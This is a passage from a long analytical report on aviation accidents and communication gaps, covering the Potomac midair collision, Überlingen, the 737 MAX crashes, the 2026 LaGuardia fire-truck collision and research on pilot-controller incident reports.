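The altimeter error had several sources. A barometric altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure, and its mechanism is allowed a small error. Airflow around the helicopter and downwash from its rotor also disturb the pressure at the sensors, and external fuel tanks like the ones this helicopter carried make the disturbance worse. Each error can be within tolerance while the total exceeds 100 feet. Mechanics and pilots check the altimeters on the ground with the rotor stopped, so they cannot detect the error the rotor causes. Investigators found the same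 discrepancy on three other Black Hawks from the battalion.

The tower and the jet's TCAS probably received the same low altitude, because the helicopter's transponder took its altitude, in steps of 100 feet, from the altimeter on the instructor's side. The helicopter also had a radar altimeter, which measures height above the surface, and it recorded 278 feet at the end. The crew's readings had already differed about four minutes before the collision, when the pilot said they were at 300 feet and the instructor answered, "roger got you at four".

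Even with a correct altimeter, the crew would have had only a slim margin. A helicopter at 200 feet over the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. Army standards also let pilots deviate 100 feet from their intended altitude. Flight tracks from 2024 and January 2025 show that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on this stretch exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

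The Army and airline pilots also understood the route differently. Three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they thought staying below the published altitude would keep them clear of airplanes, although the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had not designed the routes to do that. The approach charts for airliners did not show the helicopter routes. Of four Washington-based pilots at the airline that flew the jet, two did not know the routes existed, and only one, a former military pilot in the area, knew their locations and altitudes.

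### The controller's last two minutes

In the two minutes before the collision, the controller and the aircraft exchanged 29 transmissions on the two frequencies, and the controller spent 72 of those 120 seconds speaking or listening on the radio. Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for 12 aircraft (seven airplanes and five helicopters). Calls overlapped even though the controller was using two frequencies. An American Airlines crew's first attempt to report its approach overlapped with a call from an Air Force helicopter, and its second overlapped with a call from a medical helicopter. The crew tried a third time five seconds before the collision, and the controller was handling that call when the aircraft collided.

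The controller told investigators that the jet should have landed before the helicopter reached its path. The controller planned to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter later, but became occupied with other tasks and never did.

Others in the tower saw the workload differently. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the accident and considered asking for a separate helicopter controller, but a helicopter then left the area and the pressure eased. The supervisor, who had the authority and the staff to split the job, recalled handling only one helicopter at a time. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The Board concluded that the jobs should have been separate given the traffic that night, and that a controller handling only helicopters might have given an earlier and better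 warning. Splitting the jobs also divides information between two controllers who then have to coordinate, and some controllers preferred to combine the jobs to avoid that coordination.

Even an expert watching the traffic may take a long time to notice something unusual. Homendy cites a study by Crutchfield and colleagues (2021) in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. The two aircraft over the Potomac were closing at about 200 knots, a rate that covers nearly 0.8 nautical miles in 14 seconds and more than 11 in 204. A tower cannot rely on a controller's scan alone to detect a conflict that becomes apparent half a minute before impact.

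The conflict alert, which exists to help with this, activated 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter 16 miles to the west, and called the Black Hawk about six seconds later. That was fairly quick, given that the alert had been audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Researchers estimate that 81 to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The system uses three methods to detect conflicts but displays the same warning for all of them. The controller therefore learned that two aircraft were too close or soon would be, and had to judge the urgency from the radar picture and the view outside.

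FAA rules call for a safety alert when aircraft are unsafely close. Controllers should state where the other aircraft is, offer a way out such as a turn or climb if feasible, and end with the word "immediately". Before the collision, the controller instead asked the helicopter crew a question, told them to pass behind the jet, and said nothing to the jet's crew. The Board thinks a short question was easier under pressure because it takes less thought than working out a position, a distance and an escape manoeuvre. It concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

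The timing makes this plausible. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do, move the controls and get a response from the aircraft. An order to turn or climb would have removed some of those steps. The controller made the first call with 20 seconds left, so a few more seconds of hesitation would have used up most of the margin.

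The controller's calls to the helicopter may have reassured the jet's crew. They could hear the controller ask the helicopter about the CRJ, tell it to pass behind and approve visual separation. If they were paying attention, they would have concluded that the helicopter crew could see them and had taken responsibility for keeping clear. The party line can mislead when it carries only one side of a conversation. But the jet's pilots did not discuss these calls, and the investigators could not establish whether they had noticed them during a demanding approach.

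### What better alerts might have done

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were about a nautical mile apart. The spoken warning gave no direction, so the pilots would have had to look down at a display to learn where to search outside. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. TCAS never issued a resolution advisory, because it suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent and the jet was at about 450. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about this limit, and only one knew the altitude. A crew that did not know it could easily take the lack of an instruction to mean that the conflict was not serious.

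The NTSB simulated what a display with ADS-B In would have told the jet's crew. It would have produced two spoken alerts:

- 59 seconds before the collision: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending."
- 35 seconds before the collision: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles."

The first would have come 40 seconds before the TCAS advisory and the second 16 seconds before it. Both would also have shown the crew where to look.

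The simulation assumed equipment that the jet did not have and that no manufacturer had certified for its type. It replayed recorded traffic data through the standard alerting rules, so it shows when the alerts would have sounded but does not model what the pilots would have done. For much of the last minute they would have been looking for a small light among the lights of the city, and the helicopter stood out only in the last 10 seconds or so. But flight trials that the Board cites found that a traffic alert made a pilot's visual search eight times as effective. With 59 seconds, the crew could also have asked the controller about the traffic or abandoned the approach. The simulation is good evidence that the crew would have had a better chance, but it does not measure how much better.

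The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B because someone had set up its transponder incorrectly. The crew had switched on the relevant transponder mode about eight minutes before the collision, probably believing this would make them visible to other aircraft. The Board found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The controller already had the helicopter on radar, and the jet could not have received the signal. In the simulation, the jet gets the helicopter's position from a ground service that rebroadcasts radar data.

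The helicopter crew may have had access to a useful warning. They carried tablets with a navigation app, and one was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. According to a second simulation, the app could have warned them of traffic straight ahead, two miles away and 500 feet above, 48 seconds before the collision. But the cabin was noisy, and the tablets could not send sound to the crew's helmets. Pilots in the unit said that flying low along the routes took too much concentration for them to watch a tablet, which they usually strapped to a thigh.

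The investigators also looked at ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems meant to replace TCAS. It combines transponder replies with ADS-B data and uses a model of probable flight paths to judge threats. In this accident, the airplane version, ACAS Xa, would have issued its traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but it still would not have told the jet's crew to climb or descend, because it has the same low-altitude cut-off. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore ran simulations with different limits and equipment.

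| Change | Reduction in risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, on the helicopter, with present limits | More than 50% |

The laboratory ran each case at least 100 times with varying errors in the position data. It defined a near collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because its model did not include the size of the aircraft. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed every resolution advisory after five seconds, more consistently than real crews would. All the runs varied one encounter, so they don't show how often the lower limits would cause unnecessary manoeuvres at other airports. The cut-off exists to prevent such manoeuvres,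 and the Board recommended that the FAA first study whether lowering it is safe. ACAS Xr was still in development. The NTSB (2026) has also pressed Congress to require ADS-B In, and a later section covers that dispute.

### The probable cause

The Board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It then lists the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings about it, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. After these, it lists the helicopter crew's ineffective use of visual separation, the tower team's loss of situation awareness under a heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The Board included the limits of the alerting systems among the contributing factors.

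Unequal information was therefore one of several causes. It helps explain why the helicopter crew flew into the jet's path and why the controller expected them not to. A separate cause was the route, which left 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing airliner even when both were where they should be. With more space between the routes, the crew could have missed the same words and misread the same altimeter without a collision.

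The organisations involved also had unequal information, and this lasted years rather than seconds. Airliners within 10 nautical miles of the airport received about 15 resolution advisories a month, and helicopters routinely set them off. The helicopter operators mostly did not know this, because the crew of an aircraft without TCAS gets no sign that it has triggered an alert in another aircraft. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The jet's airline reviewed its own pilots' alerts, but could not see the FAA's wider data on how close aircraft were passing.

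The FAA had the facts but failed to act on them, judging them mainly by whether anyone had broken a rule. Its automated system produced 874 reports of potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. In March 2025, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts.

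### Two close calls in 2026

After the collision, the FAA decided to stop takeoffs and landings at the airport whenever a helicopter passed on a conflicting route. The tower can follow that rule only if it knows that a helicopter is about to move. On 4 August 2026, Marine One, the helicopter carrying President Trump, took off from a park near the White House while an Envoy Air jet was departing from runway 1. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) cites an early FAA estimate that the two aircraft came within about 0.82 miles of each other horizontally.

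Under a 2013 agreement, Marine One's crew warns the tower three minutes before takeoff. The crew made the call, but the FAA's receivers did not pick it up. Investigators learned of the call, and of a second transmission the tower missed, from a private service that records air traffic radio. *Controllers warned Marine One pilots about communication issues week before dual takeoff* (Funk, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the controller described the warning as broken and unreadable. The controller seemed surprised when the helicopter took off, and said, "OK, no three minutes, roger, proceed as briefed."

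Both sides already knew their radio link was unreliable. They had met a week earlier to discuss it and agreed on a backup method, which also failed on the day. The problem was easier to recognise than the missing word in 2025, but the warning was still lost. Marine One and the jet were again on different frequencies, so the jet's crew could not overhear the helicopter's calls either. The controller did warn the helicopter's pilots about the jet, and they saw it and waited for it to pass.

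On 20 June 2026, an American Airlines flight had clearance to take off from Boston's Logan Airport when a false warning light in the cockpit slowed its departure. *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that the controller then forgot which airplane had the clearance, and that the departing airplane and an arriving Delta flight ended up on a collision course. The Delta crew saw the other airplane and broke off the landing. *Close call at Boston's Logan Airport* (Toole and Van Cleave, 2026) reported an early estimate that the two airplanes were 300 feet apart.

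The American crew delayed because of a false warning that did not appear on any display in the tower. Controllers normally expect an airplane to leave soon after they clear it for takeoff, but this one did not. A reminder on the controller's display or an alarm based on the airplanes' actual positions might have helped with the controller's lapse of memory, but better radio reception would not have.

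The NTSB's findings on both 2026 events are preliminary. In each case, pilots saw the other aircraft in time, which supports keeping a lookout as a last defence. But both encounters happened in daylight, and the pilots did not have to pick out one light among many.

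## Accident reports: people and automated systems that held different facts

In the Potomac collision, the most damaging information gaps were between people, although a misreading altimeter and the limits of TCAS made them worse. Automation played a larger part in the accidents that follow. At Überlingen in 2002, TCAS gave two crews instructions without the controller knowing. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software acted on a false sensor reading, and the manufacturer had not told pilots the software existed. At LaGuardia Airport in 2026, a surveillance system tracked a landing jet but could not reliably track the fire truck about to cross in front of it.

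### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at flight level 360, about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles over southern Germany, where controllers in Zurich handled the traffic. The aircraft collided near Überlingen at 21:35:32 UTC, killing everyone aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders, radio recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

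One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace after a colleague went to rest at about 21:15, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors on the centre's computers, so the radar was running in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert. The controller did not know that the alert was missing. According to the BFU, the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time to move one aircraft. An audible alert still worked and sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

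The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup developed a fault. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport, and the controller tried seven times to telephone the tower there. The Airbus was on another frequency, so the controller had to roll a chair between two workstations whose radar screens were set to different scales.

Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, got a conflict alert for the two aircraft 2 minutes 8 seconds before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times but could not get through. Karlsruhe had no authority over either aircraft, and the rules required its controllers to coordinate with Zurich before speaking to the crews. The main phones were working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, who did not answer the four calls that followed.

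| Time left | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic"; they have already seen the Boeing | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot is out of the seat | Gets no alert |
| 43 s | Hear an instruction to descend to flight level 350 | Can hear the instruction | Has noticed the conflict |
| 36 s | Start down as TCAS announces "Climb, climb" | TCAS announces "Descend, descend", and they comply | Knows of neither RA |
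| 29 s | Hear the instruction again and acknowledge it | Can hear both calls | Repeats the instruction after getting no reply |
| 20 s | Hear of traffic at "2 o'clock", when it is at 10 o'clock | Descending faster on a second RA | Believes that the Boeing is level |
| 13 s | Do not react to the Boeing's report | Report a "TCAS descent" | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report |
| 8 s | TCAS announces "Increase climb"; they are still descending | Still descending | Is dealing with the Airbus |

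The controller's instruction came about a minute too late to preserve the required spacing, but it would still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended in response to TCAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the two RAs would also have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed them. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the other crew followed the controller, which is the dangerous combination in the climb-or-descend example.

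### How the controller missed the RAs

The controller could have learned of the Boeing's descent from radar or from its crew. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned level, which was within tolerance, and the next came 8 seconds before the collision.

The Boeing crew reported their resolution advisory (RA) to the controller 23 seconds after receiving it. The copilot had gone to the lavatory, so the captain had to fly the avoidance manoeuvre alone, and then the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. When it was free, both Boeing pilots began speaking at once, which garbled the start of the message. A call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest. The controller had seen the Tupolev begin its descent, considered the conflict solved and turned back to the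 Airbus.

If the controller had heard the report, there would have been only 13 seconds left to understand that both aircraft were descending, choose which one to redirect and instruct its crew. The BFU doubted that this could reliably have prevented the collision. An earlier warning would have been more useful, since the controller might not have repeated the instruction to descend.

The Tupolev's TCAS computer had also received data from the Boeing's unit, and investigators found a record in its memory that the Boeing was under a "descend" RA. The Tupolev crew's display showed their own RA and the Boeing's position, relative height and vertical trend, but not the Boeing's RA. To know that the Boeing had received the opposite instruction, they had to remember how TCAS coordinates two aircraft.

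### Why the Tupolev crew followed the controller

An instructor, also the airline's chief pilot, commanded the Tupolev and handled the radio. The pilot flying was an experienced commander under supervision. A copilot sat behind them with no assigned duties. The crew had been discussing the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute, and the controller's instruction seemed to settle what they should do.

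The copilot responded to the RA by saying, "It says climb." The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then repeated the instruction, which ended the discussion. The copilot mentioned the climb command again eight seconds before the collision, but did not insist. The BFU thought the difference in authority within the crew might have discouraged other crew members from objecting.

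The BFU suggested that the instructor made this choice because he strongly expected controllers to resolve conflicts, had reservations about letting TCAS override them, or poorly understood how TCAS coordinates its RAs, but it could not establish which. The Tupolev pilots had studied TCAS in class but had never practised with it in a simulator. They also had little experience of it in the air because Russia did not require the equipment on domestic flights.

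The Tupolev crew's written instructions conflicted. The aircraft's manual called visual lookout and correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described the response to a "climb" RA as a recommendation. Elsewhere, it prohibited manoeuvres against an RA. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, were also ambiguous. They left pilots free to exercise their "best judgement and full authority", while a clear warning against opposing an RA appeared in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. The crew broke a rule, but other passages gave them reason to think that the controller's instructions took priority.

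The controller wrongly reported traffic at 2 o'clock, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. In a dissenting statement, Russia argued that the crew could not follow the "climb" RA because they were already at 35,500 feet and had just heard that the other aircraft was above them. This helps explain why they did not change course later, but not their first choice, because the traffic report came 16 seconds after the RA.

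Russia also argued that the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision, since they could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. The party line did carry the information the captain needed, but the RA sounded in the last second of the first instruction, and the captain, alone at the controls, had to begin an urgent manoeuvre. The BFU thought that the captain had probably not worked out what the instruction meant for the Boeing.

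### How the rules on obeying RAs changed

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an RA even if a controller instructs otherwise. ICAO amended its operating procedures in November 2003 to make this the rule, and it still applies. Pilots may disregard an RA only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

Engineers also improved TCAS. The version on both aircraft could reverse an RA if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. At Überlingen, the two aircraft descended almost together, so they never met this condition. EUROCONTROL specialists had developed a change to this logic before the accident. When they simulated the accident with this change, TCAS reversed the RA, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew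 had followed the new instruction. Version 7.1 of TCAS, which includes improved reversal logic, became mandatory for existing airliners in European airspace in December 2015.

Neither change gave the controller information about an RA. The BFU therefore also recommended developing RA downlink, and researchers have since tested it in simulators. The rule's value also depends on how consistently pilots follow it, which an accident investigation cannot measure.

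### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were almost new 737 MAX 8s. In each, a single faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

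Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, the engines tended to raise the nose, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. One activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

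Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report on Flight 610 (2019) that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it shortly before the aircraft's previous flight. MCAS activated on that flight too. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew eventually stopped the stabilizer with two cutout switches that disconnected its electric motor. They continued to Jakarta and landed safely.

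The crew's written report mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the continuous stall warning, the stabilizer's movement or the switches that had stopped it. The mechanics worked on the reported faults, and the pilots who took the aircraft the next morning did not learn what had really happened.

On Flight 610, the captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall, and it continued for most of the flight. Messages showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began lowering the nose. No message identified MCAS or the sensor. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar display showed, but that figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it could not serve as an independent check. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times,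 then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset it.

A message should have warned the crew that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017 but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air accident. The message would have directed the crew's attention to the angle-of-attack sensors, though it would not have explained MCAS.

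### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and counter it quickly, even if they did not know its cause. They could hold the nose up with the control column, use the electric trim, and then follow an existing emergency procedure that included the cutout switches. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the NTSB found that the simulator tests behind this assumption reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not have to diagnose the problem while the control column shook and instruments disagreed.

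Boeing also had a warning that reaction time mattered. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, cites an internal Boeing document about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The report also describes how Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed knew of an earlier design for high-speed manoeuvres but did not know that Boeing had extended it to low speeds, a fact they needed to decide what pilots should know.

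After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault, and Boeing disclosed MCAS by name. Flight 302 still crashed. Its crew used the cutout switches, but at the aircraft's high speed, air loads made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The recorded data indicate that the crew restored electric power to the stabilizer, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Knowing about MCAS gave them a better chance of diagnosing the fault, but they also needed a procedure that worked at that speed and enough time to carry it out.

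Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, with these changes:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and the software disables it if they differ by more than a set amount.
- It activates only once for each genuine high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.
- The sensor-disagreement message works on every aircraft.
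- Airlines must train pilots in a simulator, using revised emergency procedures.

The first two changes matter most because they do not rely on the crew to discover the software's error. With only a clearer warning, two pilots would still have had to correct a powerful, repeated error during a busy climb.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

An Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing on runway 4 at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing both pilots. Thirty-nine others aboard the jet and the truck went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The truck was leading a convoy of seven vehicles to an airliner that had declared an emergency near the terminal. The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 23 April, gives a timeline but no probable cause.

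The convoy's first call to the tower, about 97 seconds before the collision, coincided with another transmission and did not get through. The jet was then 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing. The crew of one truck tried again 34 seconds later, then asked the crew of another, Truck 1, to make the call. The controller cleared "Truck 1 and company" to cross about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was 4,400 feet from the crossing and about 130 feet above the ground. If the first call had gotten through, the convoy might have crossed earlier, depending on how quickly all seven vehicles could have been ready.

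A missing fact does not readily explain the clearance, because the same controller had cleared the jet to land two minutes earlier and ASDE-X was tracking it. The other controller in the tower was coordinating the emergency, so the first had begun transmitting on the ground frequency as well as the runway frequency. Flight delays had pushed late-evening traffic to more than double the scheduled level, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash*. These conditions could have contributed to a lapse, but the investigators have not yet said whether they did.

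The jet's crew might have caught the error over the party line, since their cockpit recorder picked up both the truck's request and the clearance to cross. But they were seconds from landing, and the preliminary report does not say whether they noticed it.

### One system, two different warnings

ASDE-X did not sound an alarm in the tower. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, so the system tracked them by radar echoes. The echoes merged and separated as the vehicles waited close together, and the display showed only two targets. The software could not form a reliable track for Truck 1, so it could not predict that the truck would meet the jet.

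The same system did operate the runway entrance lights correctly. These red lights, set into the taxiway, warn anyone about to enter the runway that an aircraft is approaching. The system can turn them on by tracking the aircraft, without tracking the vehicle being warned. They came on 33 seconds before the collision, when Truck 1 was stopped about 460 feet from the runway edge. The truck began moving 16 seconds later and drove towards the lights after receiving the controller's clearance.

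FAA guidance is to stop at red lights and query the clearance. As at Überlingen, an automated warning conflicted with a controller's instruction and should have taken priority. The preliminary report does not establish whether the truck's crew saw the lights or how they interpreted them. The crew's tablet could show nearby aircraft and warn them that they were approaching a runway, but could not predict a collision.

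The lights went out about three seconds before the collision because the system is designed to turn them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing, so that waiting traffic can move promptly. The truck was already at the runway edge by then, travelling at about 30 mph, so the lights going out did not prompt its driver to enter.

### A call without a clear addressee

The controller noticed the conflict and called "stop" directly after giving an instruction to another airliner, but Truck 1's turret operator did not know who the call was for. A summary of the jet's cockpit recording in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) places the first order to Truck 1 nine seconds before the collision. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's account, the controller repeated "stop" four times before saying "Truck 1", so listeners briefly had no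 call sign to tell them that the controller was no longer addressing the airliner.

Interpolation between the positions in the preliminary report puts the truck roughly 300 feet from the runway edge, moving at about 20 mph, when the first call began. A driver who reacted promptly should have been able to stop. By the controller's next call, four seconds before the collision, the truck was just over 100 feet from the edge and moving at 29 mph. A two-second reaction would have used 85 feet of that distance before braking began.

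Press accounts disagree about who made the call that the turret operator first heard. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes it to the controller, and Newsday (2026) to another firefighter. The driver of another truck did tell investigators that she saw the jet and called "stop, stop, stop" over the radio. No recording exists of the fire crews' own channel. The turret operator remembered hearing the words on the tower frequency, which suggests that the controller made the call, but that memory may be wrong.

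### Vehicle transponders and the unfinished inquiry

The FAA had already encouraged airports to put transponders on fire trucks, Shepardson reported for Reuters. FODNews (2026) lists a May 2025 FAA notice on the subject, *Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters*. These devices broadcast a vehicle's identity and position. The notice was advisory, so airports did not have to install them.

A transponder would probably have given ASDE-X a usable track, but the warning might have come only slightly earlier. Truck 1 started moving about 17 seconds before the collision, and the controller called "stop" about eight seconds later. An alarm triggered by the truck's movement could have sounded at most about eight seconds before that call, and the controller would still have needed to radio the crew. A few seconds would still have mattered because the first call was unclear. An alert sent directly to the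 driver could have saved more time.

The findings may still change. At a briefing two days after the accident, the NTSB could not say who had been doing the ground controller's job. Its April report explained how the two people in the tower had divided the work. In June, the agency's investigation page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), still gave that account and marked it as preliminary. The NTSB expected to publish its final report between March 2027 and March 2028, 12 to 24 months after the accident.

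### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident investigations are unusually good at establishing who could have known what, and when. At Überlingen, investigators could match a pilot's words to a TCAS resolution advisory, a radar update and a call on another frequency, often to the second. They could also rerun the encounter with both crews following their TCAS instructions. Interviewing a single participant could not have produced either result.

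But the records have gaps. Zurich had no microphone recording the sounds of the control room, so the BFU relied on people's memories to conclude that nobody heard the audible alert. It later recommended installing such microphones. Its detailed account also gives two different times for when the Boeing's descent became visible on radar, 20 seconds before the collision in one passage and eight in another, probably because the earlier update showed a change too small to stand out. *Final Report*, a later reanalysis of the investigation, also found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version.

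Investigators who agree on a timeline may still disagree about causes. The BFU's appendices include the *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* and dissenting statements from three countries. Russia stressed the controller's false traffic information. Switzerland wanted the causes to include the Tupolev's descent below its assigned level, while Bahrain thought the conclusions understated the failures of the Swiss air traffic organisation. Each country had some connection with the people or organisations under scrutiny, but the arguments should be judged on their merits. A similar dispute followed the Ethiopian accident, when the NTSB argued that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

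The hindsight bias that Woods and Cook describe can affect all these judgements. A reader of the Überlingen report knows from the first page that the Boeing will descend, but the Tupolev's instructor had to choose within seconds without knowing this.

The greatest limitation is that investigators select these flights because they ended badly. To estimate how dangerous an information gap is, one would need:

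risk of an accident when the gap occurs = accidents with the gap ÷ all flights with the gap

Accident reports show how many accidents involved an information gap, but rarely how often such gaps occurred overall. The report on a collision in which a crew defied a resolution advisory (RA) could read exactly the same whether one in ten such crews collided or one in 100,000. Comparing the risk with and without the gap would also require records of ordinary flights on which everybody had the right information.

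These cases also include evidence of similar situations that did not end in a crash. For years, Zurich had left one controller in charge on quiet nights. In 2001, the controller in the Überlingen accident had been involved in another loss of separation while working a sector alone, and the BFU thought that incident demonstrated the value of the conflict alert. The Lion Air aircraft landed safely with the same faulty sensor the night before it crashed. Over Japan in January 2001, the crew of one airliner followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their RA, while the crew of another followed theirs. Both aircraft descended, as at Überlingen, but the pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision. The violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

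## Incident reports, interviews and surveys

Most misunderstandings between pilots and controllers don't lead to a crash or a formal investigation. The people involved can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary and confidential scheme that NASA runs for US aviation. NASA publishes the reports without details such as aircraft registration or exact time. Loukopoulos and Barshi note in *Close interactions of the disconnected kind* that these reports give the reporters' own perspective on events they believe compromised safety.

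Information problems are very common in incident reports. NASA's *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (1981) found them in over 70% of 28,000 reports from the first five years of the agency's incident reporting scheme. The share among all incidents may differ, because people choose what to report. If they were three times as likely to report an incident that involved an information problem, 70% of reports would correspond to about 44% of incidents; if they were a third as likely, about 88%. Nobody knows the real ratio. Like accident reports, incident reports also can't be used to calculate the risk per flight.

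People also have to notice a problem before they can report it. The Black Hawk crew over the Potomac did not know that they had missed the word "circling", and if they had not collided with another aircraft, they would have had nothing to report. Most reports come from only one side, and because identifying details are removed, researchers can't easily find the other party or check the radar record. The reports are better evidence of what kinds of misunderstanding happen, how people discover them and what they do next.

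### Three kinds of disconnect

Bearman, Paletz and colleagues (2010), in *The breakdown of coordinated decision making in distributed systems*, used ASRS reports in this way. They looked at how joint decisions between pilots and controllers break down, and how the two sides recover. They then repeated the analysis on transcripts from Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission whose crew and ground controllers had to improvise a return after an explosion on board. A breakdown, in their terms, is a temporary loss of the ability to work together effectively. It usually contains one or more disconnects, which are single mismatches between the parties. They found three types:

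- In an operational disconnect, the parties have different plans, or one does something the other did not expect.
- In an informational disconnect, they have different facts. At Überlingen, the controller believed that the Boeing was level when its crew knew they were descending.
- In an evaluative disconnect, they have the same facts but judge them differently. A captain and a controller might look at the same gap between two storms and disagree about whether it is wide enough to fly through.

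In *Fearless Steps APOLLO*, Oard, Bearman and colleagues give an example from Apollo 13. About 62 hours into the flight, one person in mission control was planning to hold the spacecraft in a nearly fixed attitude while the crew slept. Another interrupted because they wanted it to roll. Oard and colleagues report that the original Apollo 13 analysis found 204 disconnects in total.

In both the ASRS reports and the Apollo transcripts, evaluative disconnects were significantly harder to resolve than the other types. This is probably because one sentence can supply the fact missing in an informational disconnect, but when both sides already have the fact, they have to explain their reasons. Those reasons may include different goals, experience or ideas of acceptable risk, and a busy radio frequency leaves little time to explain them. Bearman and colleagues found subtle differences even in what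 pilots and controllers meant by operational safety. *Pilot-ATC Communication Conflicts*, another analysis of ASRS reports, also describes differences in how the two sides perceived risk.

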